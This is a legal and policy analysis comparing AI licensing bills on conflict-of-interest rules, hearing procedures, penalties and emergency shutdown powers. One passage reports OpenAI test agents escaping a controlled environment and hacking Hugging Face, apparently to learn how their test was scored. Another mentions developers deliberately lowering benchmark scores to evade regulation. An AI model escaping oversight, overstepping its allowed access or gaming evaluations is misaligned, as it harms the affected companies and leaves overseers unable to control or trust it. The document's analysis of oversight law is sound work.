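General ethics law already covers everyone who would work on AI licensing in a federal department. One criminal statute bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their finances, and another restricts what they may do for private clients after they leave. The licensing proposals differ in how much they add to these rules.

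The Blumenthal–Hawley framework calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules to prevent industry capture and the revolving door, but does not specify them. The 2024 model act has the strictest rules. According to Mowshowitz, nobody senior at the agency could own AI-related stock or have worked at a frontier laboratory within the past three years. After leaving, senior officials could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation" from an employer. Mowshowitz shared the concern about revolving doors but also worried that these rules were too harsh.

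These rules would exclude many of the people who know the most. An official who took office in December 2026 would have had to leave a frontier laboratory by December 2023, and so would have no inside experience of current training methods. The act would also let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base pay in many posts. At the top of the general federal pay scale, which is a little over $160,000 before adjustments for location, that would be roughly $245,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often in stock that a senior official would have to sell. A narrower rule could let recent employees join if they sold their shares and stayed out of decisions about their former employer. But because the agency would regulate so few developers, they might have to recuse themselves from much of its work.

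To make recruitment easier, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would let the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. The bill adds no conflict-of-interest rule of its own. It authorizes $50 million for the office, so paying all 50 people $500,000 a year would use half of that in the first year. They would also have little job protection, which would make poor hires easier to replace but would make all of them easier to pressure.

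The FRONTIER Act's special rules apply to private auditors and assessors. An auditor of a large developer cannot have a financial interest in the company or charge a fee that depends on the result. The Under Secretary would write the rules for assessors of very large developers, which must cover an assessor's sources of funding and provide for checks on the independence of its staff and leaders. The bill does not extend the ban on result-based fees to assessors, although their judgments matter more. It should, because each very large developer chooses its own assessor, and an assessor might have only a few possible clients.

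If the independence rules are too strict, there may be no assessors. A very large developer's duty to hire one begins at least 90 days after it reaches that size, and the bill allows up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization able to do the work. If no organization both knows enough about frontier models and is independent enough of the companies that build them, that year never starts. The bill has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report annually on the number of licensed assessors and on barriers to entry, but it doesn't provide a government assessor as a substitute.

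## Hearings on denial, suspension, revocation and penalties

Whoever decides on a license also needs a procedure for hearing the developer. The 2024 model act has one for ordinary applications. The other texts provide less or nothing, so the APA and the Due Process Clause would supply much of the missing procedure. Both protect a company that already holds a license better than one that is applying. Fines are a separate problem because the Constitution often requires a jury for them.

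### The ordinary procedure in each text

As Mowshowitz reads it, the 2024 model act gives a panel of three judges 60 days to evaluate an application, with help from private technical evaluators. The panel usually passes or fails the application, but it can also impose conditions or ask for revisions. A company that loses can appeal to the standing appeals board, which may decide the case afresh. His account mentions no oral hearing and no right to answer what the evaluators tell the panel. A drafter should add a right to answer, since an evaluator's mistake about a single test could decide the case.

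The act allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet its deadline, and Mowshowitz thought the act's approach to this too relaxed. A developer may not proceed without a permit, so every late decision is in effect a temporary refusal. By contrast, until 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act let a manufacturer start producing a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within the review period, normally 90 days. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on each chemical first. Applying the old chemicals rule to the most dangerous AI systems would be risky, because a backlog would put unreviewed models on the market.

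The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act does not provide for a hearing at any point. It gives the Under Secretary 90 days for a review, but that period starts only when the Under Secretary accepts the developer's notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. A developer whose model is prohibited gets an explanation and whatever technical feedback the Under Secretary thinks appropriate. It can then ask the Under Secretary for another review, which may take 90 days, and ask the Secretary to change the result, which may take 90 more. With five days for each notice from the Under Secretary, a developer that used both options in turn could wait 280 days after its first notice was accepted, plus the time it needs to prepare its requests.

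Missing one of the bill's deadlines would probably have different consequences from missing another. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department missed a 120-day deadline for deciding whether a county had misspent federal grants. The Supreme Court held that the department could still act, because Congress had attached no consequence to lateness. A prohibition issued late, on day 100, would probably survive for the same reason. But the bill allows a prohibition only if notice is given within five days of finishing the review, so notice on the sixth day could void the prohibition.

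The proposal also has no revocation clause. A review starts when a developer gives notice that it wants to deploy, so the Under Secretary would have no clear way to reopen the case if a model turned out to be dangerous a year after release.

The only ordinary license under the FRONTIER Act is the assessor's. The Under Secretary must write application procedures and provide for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licenses. The bill sets no deadline for these decisions and gives the assessor no hearing or internal appeal.

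| Text | Time to decide | Chance to be heard | Review inside the government | Ordinary revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | None | None | None | Not addressed |
| 2024 model act | 60 days | Application to a panel, which may ask for revisions | Standing appeals board | Not in Mowshowitz's account |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | 90 days from acceptance of notice | Explanation after the decision | Second review, then the Secretary | No clause |
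| 2025 model act | Not in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary |
| Risk Evaluation Act | None | None | None | No permission to revoke |
| FRONTIER Act, assessors | None | None | None | Mandatory on listed findings |

### What the APA supplies

If a statute lets an agency refuse a license but sets no procedure, section 555 of the APA requires little more than that the agency promptly notify the applicant and briefly state its grounds, unless they are obvious. A court that thinks this unfair may require more only if the APA, another statute or the Constitution does. The Supreme Court held this in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), where a company complained that a federal agency had ordered it to take back its pension plans without first showing it the evidence or the standards.

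If a bill uses the phrase "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", sections 554, 556 and 557 apply and require something close to a trial. A neutral official presides. Each side may present evidence, rebut the other's and cross-examine witnesses where needed to bring out the facts. The decision must rest on the hearing record, and staff who investigated or prosecuted the case may not help decide it.

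A bill that promises only a "hearing" can lead to a dispute over whether it requires a trial-type procedure. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the words "after hearing" did not require one for a general rule on freight car charges. The Seventh Circuit reached a similar result for an individual license in *City of West Chicago v. NRC* (1983), where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided on written submissions. The D.C. Circuit later deferred to an agency's own reading of the word, but *Loper Bright* has since removed the basis for that deference. A drafter who wants a trial-type hearing should therefore use the full phrase "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", and one who wants a written hearing should say so expressly.

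Even when a statute requires a hearing "on the record", the APA is more flexible about first-time license applications. The agency may take all or part of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice any party, and the rule separating investigators from decision makers does not apply. Section 554 also exempts decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An AI license that depended only on a benchmark score might fall within this exemption, but a decision on whether a developer has "sufficiently mitigated" a risk would not, because it also requires judgment.

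Under section 558(c), before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show that the holder complies or to start complying. In *Blackwell College of Business v. Attorney General* (1971), the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to a business school after the immigration service had withdrawn the school's approval to enroll foreign students. The Seventh Circuit held in *Gallagher & Ascher v. Simon* (1982) that the section does not itself create a right to a trial-type hearing. The section also keeps a license for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

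The duty to give this second chance has two exceptions. The first is willful conduct, which the Seventh Circuit read in *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), a commodities case, to include careless disregard of statutory requirements. The second applies when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI agency would often rely on the safety exception for a model that helps with weapons, but it would have more trouble explaining why it could not give a licensee time to correct a late report.

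Section 558(c) would matter a good deal to the FRONTIER Act's assessors, because the bill requires revocation on certain findings but sets out no procedure for it. An assessor with outdated methods could use the second chance that section provides to adopt new ones. But if a model it verified had already failed, the assessor would have to rely on the bill's narrow defense for assessors whose advice was ignored.

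A very large developer must retain a licensed assessor, but the bill sets no grace period for replacing one that loses its license. The developer would probably have no constitutional right to take part in the revocation proceeding. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government ended the home's eligibility for federal payments, even though they might have to move. The bill could fix the problem by giving the developer, for example, 90 days to find another assessor.

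### Applicants and license holders

An applicant's right to due process depends heavily on how Congress writes the criteria. The Supreme Court remarked in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that applicants for a benefit, as opposed to current recipients, have a protected property interest in it. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court added that a benefit is not an entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion. A developer applying for a license would therefore have a weak claim under the 2024 model act and a much stronger one under a "shall-issue" statute.

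A refusal based on character may be different. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the Supreme Court held that New York had denied a man due process by refusing to admit him to the bar without letting him confront his accusers. The analogy is imperfect because a company is not a person seeking to enter a profession, but the case is another reason to tell an applicant what counted against its reputation.

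License holders have a much better claim to fair procedure, and Congress cannot remove it by writing a poor procedure into the same statute. Ohio law allowed certain public employees to be fired only for cause and gave them a limited procedure for challenging a dismissal. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that once a state creates such a right, the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking it away. The employees were entitled to notice and a chance to respond before dismissal, even though a fuller hearing would follow. If an AI statute allows revocation only for cause, the developer is entitled to fair procedure even if the statute does not provide it.

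Under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the developer holds no license, but it owns the model that the government wants to keep off the market. The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the President ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. A developer facing a prohibition could ask for the same, and the explanation that the bill provides after the decision would probably not be enough. The government could easily fix this by sending the developer a draft decision with the unclassified test results and allowing two weeks for a reply.

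### Revoking the license of a deployed model

Suppose a model has been on the market for six months when new tests suggest that it gives meaningful help with making a pathogen. The agency wants to revoke the license, and the statute allows revocation only for cause. The *Mathews* factors then determine how extensive a hearing the agency must hold before revoking. It could revoke after an exchange of papers, a ten-day hearing with experts from both sides, or a full hearing of 60 days. If it revokes before a full hearing, it would hold one within 60 days.

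These figures are invented, but they show how the factors work against each other:

- **Private interest:** the developer loses $10 million for each day the model is off the market.
- **Risk of error:** the agency's paper decision is wrong one time in five. The ten-day hearing would catch half of these mistakes and the full hearing all of them.
- **Government interest:** if the agency is right about the model, there is a small chance of a $500 billion catastrophe during the 60 days that a full hearing takes.

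Revoking a license on written submissions alone costs the developer an expected $120 million, which is 60 days' losses multiplied by the one-in-five chance that the agency is wrong. Holding the full hearing first removes that loss, but it exposes the public to the model for 60 more days in the four cases out of five where the agency is right. The ten-day hearing cuts the developer's expected loss to $60 million and the public's extra exposure to 10 days.

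| Chance of catastrophe in 60 days, if the agency is right | Revoke on the papers | Ten-day hearing first | Full hearing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $120 million | $67 million | $40 million |
| 3 in 10,000 | $120 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $120 million | $127 million | $400 million |

On these assumptions, the full hearing has the lowest expected cost when the danger is below roughly 2 in 10,000, and the short hearing does when it is between roughly 2 and 9 in 10,000. Above that, immediate revocation is slightly better than a short hearing. A statute that required the same procedure for all revocations would therefore require the wrong one for many of them.

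Courts weigh the *Mathews* factors by judgment rather than by calculation. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a truck driver's license under a points system without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation because he could have contested each traffic conviction in court, the revocation followed almost automatically from those convictions, and road safety required prompt action. An agency that revokes an AI license because the developer has stopped paying for required insurance could rely on *Dixon*. A disputed finding about biological risk leaves more room for error, so a court would be more likely to require the agency to let the developer respond before revocation.

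A second test may be the best safeguard for that dispute. As in *Mathews*, most of the evidence would be on paper. Cross-examining the tester might reveal little, but a rerun by the developer could show that a wrong setting produced the result. If the test is classified, the agency could use an outside expert with a security clearance.

The government would also have a weaker reason to skip a hearing if the developer had already published the weights. Revocation cannot recall them, so acting ten days sooner would have little benefit.

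### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", broadly the kinds of cases that English courts of law, rather than courts of equity, once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used its own administrative process to fine a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they had a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because civil penalties punish wrongdoing, which made the case one for a court of law. Securities fraud was also closely related to fraud at common law.

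*Jarkesy* left open how many other agencies' fines were invalid. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the decision could put more than 200 statutes in doubt. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was soon defending its own penalty system in court, after it fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit ruled for AT&T, but the Second Circuit ruled against Verizon.

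In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute by upholding the FCC's procedure, eight to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The commission sends a company a notice of the suspected violation and the facts behind it, considers a written reply, and then issues an order assessing a penalty. The company can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department, which has five years to sue but does not have to. If it sues, a jury decides the facts anew. The order itself does not create a duty to pay. No interest accrues, nonpayment carries no penalty, and the commission may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could garnish wages to collect its fines.

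AT&T and Verizon also argued that an order harms a company's reputation even if the company never has to pay. The Court replied that this can happen to any party early in a case and has never been enough to require a jury. Justice Thomas, dissenting, agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but would have returned the money because the companies had paid believing they had to. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* stresses that the Court relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury before anyone could enforce the penalties. A drafter who wants the same protection should write that right into the bill.

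Neither case casts much doubt on an agency's power to revoke a license without a jury. Revocation is not a money penalty, and agencies have long made such decisions themselves. *Jarkesy* concerned only civil penalties, however, so this is a prediction about how courts would treat revocation. A sensible division would let the AI agency revoke licenses and have a court impose fines.

### The penalty clauses compared

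| Text | Penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model act | 10 to 25 years in prison for felonies; six months to a year for misdemeanors, plus fines | A criminal court |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Up to $1 million a day | The Under Secretary |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | A criminal court |
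| Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration failures | A court, in a suit by the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for willful violations, up to $1 million and 10 years in prison | A court |

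The fine in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act is the most vulnerable to a challenge under *Jarkesy*. The Under Secretary "shall issue" it, and the bill neither provides for a jury trial nor bars the government from collecting the fine before one. General debt-collection law could let the government deduct the fine from federal payments to the developer.

The government's best reply is *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules had no close equivalent in the common law, and a duty to test a model for biological risk might not have one either. *Jarkesy* distinguished *Atlas Roofing* without overruling it, so the outcome is uncertain. A simpler approach would let the Under Secretary propose a fine that the government could collect only after a new trial in court.

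The Risk Evaluation Act provides that a violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day", but does not specify who imposes the fine or whether it is civil or criminal. If the fine is civil and the government sues for it, *Tull v. United States* (1987) entitles the developer to have a jury decide whether it broke the law, while the judge sets the amount. If the fine is criminal, the jury must also find how many days the violation lasted. The Supreme Court held this in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), where a company that had stored mercury without a permit faced a fine of up to $50,000 a day.

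Under this minimum, a developer that hands over a requested document 30 days late owes at least $30 million, the same as one that deploys an untested model for 30 days. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveler whose only crime was failing to report that he was taking it abroad. The bill also gives a developer no way to contest a request for its weights before the fines start, even if it thinks the Energy Department does not need them. The clause would be much easier to defend if it set a maximum instead of a minimum and paused the fines during a good-faith dispute.

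The 2024 model act punishes its most serious offenses with prison. According to Mowshowitz, the felonies are defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, knowingly lying in an application, and fraudulently promising safety precautions. Because the government would have to prove knowledge or defiance, he guessed that nobody would fear prison without deserving it. Felony defendants would have a jury, so *Jarkesy* is no obstacle.

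Mowshowitz found a bad incentive in the misdemeanors. A developer that builds a frontier model without applying commits a misdemeanor, while one that applies, is refused and trains anyway commits a felony. A company that expects a refusal and intends to train regardless would therefore risk a year in prison if it doesn't apply and at least ten if it does. Congress could remove this incentive by punishing both kinds of knowing violation equally. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to escape regulation is also only a misdemeanor. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application.

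The FRONTIER Act fits the case law best because it requires a suit for every civil penalty. The Congressional Research Service sees a weakness in court enforcement because the Justice Department may decline to sue even after an agency has found a violation. The Act reduces this weakness by letting state attorneys general who have opted in bring the case themselves, except over emergency orders. They must normally notify the federal government first, and a federal suit over the same violations takes priority.

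These fines do not apply to assessors. The bill forbids them from knowingly making misrepresentations in their reports, but the penalty clause for that part of the bill covers only developers. An assessor that lied could lose its license or face an injunction, and general federal law on false statements might apply.

Fines must also be large enough to deter violations. A developer that earns $10 million a day from a prohibited model could pay the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act's fine of $1 million a day and keep $9 million, so enforcement would depend on injunctions and the threat of prison. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for breaking an emergency order would take the full $10 million.

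An AI licensing agency will want to count past violations when a developer applies again, but the FCC's system would make this awkward when a penalty is unresolved. The Supreme Court noted that the FCC may consider the facts underlying such a penalty in a later proceeding if the company can contest them anew. An AI statute could adopt the same rule, so that the agency could count a violation against an applicant only after a court judgment or after the applicant has had a chance to dispute the facts in the licensing case.

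### Repeated chances and the wrong error

Mowshowitz objected to the model act's repeated appeals by contrasting AI licensing with criminal law, which protects defendants because its priority is to avoid punishing the innocent. He thought approving a dangerous model was the worse error in licensing, so he would rather make the requirements less stringent and allow fewer attempts.

Letting refused companies appeal can increase the number of dangerous models approved. Suppose 100 companies apply, 90 with safe models and 10 with dangerous ones. The panel wrongly refuses 20 percent of the safe models and wrongly approves 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Every refused company appeals, and the board looks at each case afresh with the same error rates. The appeals reduce the number of safe models refused from 18 to about 4, but they nearly double the expected number of dangerous models approved,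 from 0.5 to almost 1. They do more harm than good if approving one dangerous model is more than about 30 times as bad as refusing a safe one, which may well be the case for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Most of the danger in the example comes from the board's power to decide the whole case afresh. If the board could reverse a refusal only by identifying a specific error in the panel's reasoning, a dangerous model would be much less likely to get through on a second opinion. Abolishing the board would not solve the problem, because a refused company could still sue and, if it won, would usually get a second decision from the agency. The board also lets specialists correct a plain mistake before judges see it, which matters because a safe model has value to its users as well as its developer.

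In a trial-type hearing, the APA normally places the burden of proof on whoever seeks the order, so an applicant must show that it qualifies for a license, and an agency must prove its case for revoking one. Under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the Under Secretary must find an insufficiently mitigated risk to block even a first release, so the developer wins doubtful cases. A statute could instead put the burden on the applicant at every level of appeal. For the most dangerous class of systems, it could also require both the panel and the board to approve. At the error rates above, if the two bodies erred independently, one in 400 dangerous models would pass.

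Mowshowitz's objection applies more strongly to the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, although he was not writing about it. The Under Secretary must conduct another review whenever the developer of a prohibited model asks for one, and the bill does not limit the number of requests. A developer could keep asking until a new Under Secretary took office. Congress could guarantee one such review and allow more only if the developer has changed the model or has new test results.

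## Emergency powers to stop a model

Licensing hearings take weeks or months, which is too long if a model is already attacking computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Several proposals would let officials stop a model first and hear the developer afterwards. The 2024 model act and the FRONTIER Act have the most detailed designs. A third text, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is useful for comparison. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company.

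| | 2024 model act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The President declares an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | AI-related risk to national security | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Whom it can stop | One company or the whole industry | A named developer and those acting with it | A named company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from such systems |
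| Time limit | One year, unless Congress agrees to more | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Chance to be heard | Not in the published accounts | Before the order, unless there is no time; hearing afterwards on request | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days |

### A year of emergency under the 2024 model act

Under the 2024 model act, as Mowshowitz describes it, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year because of an AI-related risk to national security. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, require safety precautions, limit access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, quotes some of the clauses. One would give power to "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights",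 and another would let officials bar named people from using or going near a system. The last would allow any other action that fits the statutory scheme and that the Administrator thinks necessary against an imminent major security risk.

Neil Chilson attacked these powers in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without the President. Once the President had declared an emergency, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, disputed the six months in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024), writing that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. Neither man describes a hearing for the companies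 during that time.

Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but defended these powers. He asked what a President who concluded that an AI system posed an imminent existential threat should do other than order it shut down. He thought the government would act anyway, and he preferred an open power to one that officials improvised under another name. This is a good argument for some emergency power, but not for one this broad. A President does not need authority to halt an industry for a year in order to stop one dangerous project, although a flaw common to every frontier model might justify a short moratorium.

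The one-year limit is stricter than the general law. Under the National Emergencies Act, a President can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end it only with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades. A bill with the model act's limit should also bar the President from declaring a new emergency on the same facts when the first one expires.

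Companies would have weaker hearing rights under a general moratorium than under an order against a single company, because under *Bi-Metallic* a general rule does not require individual hearings.

The act also directs courts to "amend" any unconstitutional part so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution allows. Mowshowitz thought this sensible. A court could strike down the moratorium, or read it narrowly if its wording permits, but would almost certainly refuse to write a new one. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to rewrite an overbroad ban on depictions of animal cruelty.

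The Center for AI Policy's summary of its 2025 model act gives no trigger, duration or list of emergency powers, so a drafter should compare the two full texts before assuming that the 2024 limits carried over.

### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

A final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce must state the facts and main reasons in writing, and must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

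The finding needs to include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who never did would never have to prepare an assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would fix this.

An order can be limited to one use, one group of customers or one channel of access, and it may apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. It must describe the dangerous conduct, give a timeline for compliance and state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. If the developer could remove the danger by fixing something, the order must describe the fix.

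The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this includes every existing catastrophic risk, because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm. For example, a model that might help someone cause a disaster in five years would qualify because it poses a risk today. A court would probably reject this reading because it would make the word "imminent" redundant. But the Secretary and a developer could still reasonably disagree about whether the harm must be days, weeks or months away.

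Federal surface mining law has a better definition of imminent danger to the public, which is a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it. An AI statute could similarly allow emergency orders only when harm is likely to occur before the ordinary procedures could prevent it.

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no minimum probability, so one Secretary might require a chance of one in ten and another one in 10,000. The bill excludes some risks, including those from lawful federal activity and from information already public in a similar form. Damage to intangible property counts toward the $1 billion threshold, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

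### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

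The break-in was the kind of conduct the FRONTIER Act covers. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the agents had evaded OpenAI's control. But the harm fell far short of the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. No deaths or injuries have come to light, and nothing made public suggests damage on that scale.

The Secretary could act before such harm occurred, because the definition refers to risk. The Secretary could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might next plant malicious code in software that thousands of businesses download. Human attackers did this in 2017, when they spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

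Even so, the Secretary would have to show that OpenAI's continued use of these models made a disaster of that size foreseeable, material and impending. The attack ran from July 11 to 13. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. An order after that date to suspend the models completely would have been hard to defend.

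A ban on running similar tests on computers that can reach the internet would have been more reasonable. But the bill requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a narrow restriction as for a total halt. A drafter could set a lower threshold for orders that only require better safeguards, as Trahan's revised bill may do.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the loss of control to the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, but the Secretary would have had no power to respond. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four triggers for reporting a "critical safety incident" require no harm, while the power to act applies only to large events.

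The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold. It covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and a loss of control even if it causes no damage. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of shutdown controls, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the bill might not apply to that breach, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were being tested.

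The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. That is probably the better reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have an argument. The posted text is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. They could fix the problem by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

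### The calendar for an emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing when serving the order and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

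Once the Secretary serves the provisional order, the developer has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first.

To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional order is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days and requires the full written finding. Before issuing it, the Secretary must either decide the developer's application or, if there is none, wait until the ten days have passed. In the table below, day 0 is the day of service.

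| What happens | Hearing decision | When a final order may issue | When the final order lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer applies on day 1 | Due by day 31 | Days 31 to 38, if the decision comes on day 31 | Days 121 to 128 |
| Developer applies on day 10 | Due by day 40 | Days 40 to 45, if the decision comes on day 40 | Days 130 to 135 |
| Developer does not apply | None | Days 11 to 45 | Days 101 to 135 |
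| Developer applies on day 10; Secretary decides late, on day 43 | Due by day 40 | Days 43 to 45, if the late decision is valid | Days 133 to 135 |
| Developer applies on day 10; no decision by day 45 | Due by day 40 | Never | No final order |

Issuing a final order on the last day of each range is risky. The provisional order lapses "upon" the 45th day, or the seventh day after the hearing decision, so a developer could argue that a final order signed that afternoon came too late. When the 45-day limit applies, a careful Secretary would therefore treat day 44 as the deadline, which leaves only four days after a hearing decision on day 40.

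A developer that applies on day 1 gets an earlier decision, but the Secretary has a reason under the bill to decide late. The final order is due seven days after the decision, so deciding a week late, on day 38 instead of day 31, moves the deadline for the order from day 38 to day 45. The seven days should run from the date the decision was due, if that is earlier than the date it was made.

Missing the deadline completely is much more serious. If the developer has applied and the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer issue a final one. The bill also forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The government could therefore lose its power to stop a dangerous model because a hearing took too long. A decision on day 43 would probably still be valid under *Brock v. Pierce County*,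 but one after day 45 would not, because the bill itself specifies what happens then.

This strict rule protects developers from repeated temporary orders. Congress could allow one extension of a few days, with written reasons, when the developer's requests have delayed the hearing. This would keep most of that protection and reduce the danger.

Even if the developer wins its hearing, the provisional order can remain in force for another seven days after the decision, although the Secretary must rescind it if the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also does not expressly require the government to win the hearing before a final order can be issued. A court would very likely reject a final order that contradicted the hearing decision, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the provisional order to end as soon as the developer wins.

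The developer can also apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. An application on day 1 would get an answer by day 15, much sooner than the hearing decision. But this route does not expressly give the developer access to the evidence or put the burden of proof on the Secretary. If the Secretary refuses, later applications need new facts to avoid summary denial.

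The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts but no new hearing. A model could thus stay off the market for two years with only one hearing, held in the first six weeks. A right to another hearing at every second renewal would place little burden on the government.

The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days. Under *Chadha*, Congress could not cancel the order by committee vote, but it could question the Secretary or pass a law. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals but not provisional ones, so customers might lose access for weeks without an official explanation. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to notify its users.

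### Evidence and burden at the hearing

At the expedited hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, which may be a lower standard than it sounds. In federal contracting, officials can suspend a company on "adequate evidence", meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief that something occurred. To bar a company for longer, they need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the facts are more likely than not to be true. If courts gave "adequate evidence" the same meaning here, the Secretary could win the hearing by showing only a reasonable belief.

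That would suit a provisional order lasting a few weeks. But the same hearing also allows a 90-day final order and its renewals, for which a preponderance standard would be more appropriate.

The developer must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified information, though it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. The Secretary would therefore have to give secret intelligence to the company or issue the order without relying on it. *Ralls* required the government to share only unclassified evidence. A drafter could follow that rule and also let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence.

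### Modified and derived models

A developer could try to avoid an order by slightly changing a model and renaming it. The FRONTIER Act therefore extends each order to models made by modifying the original, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model developed after the order is served and trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations.

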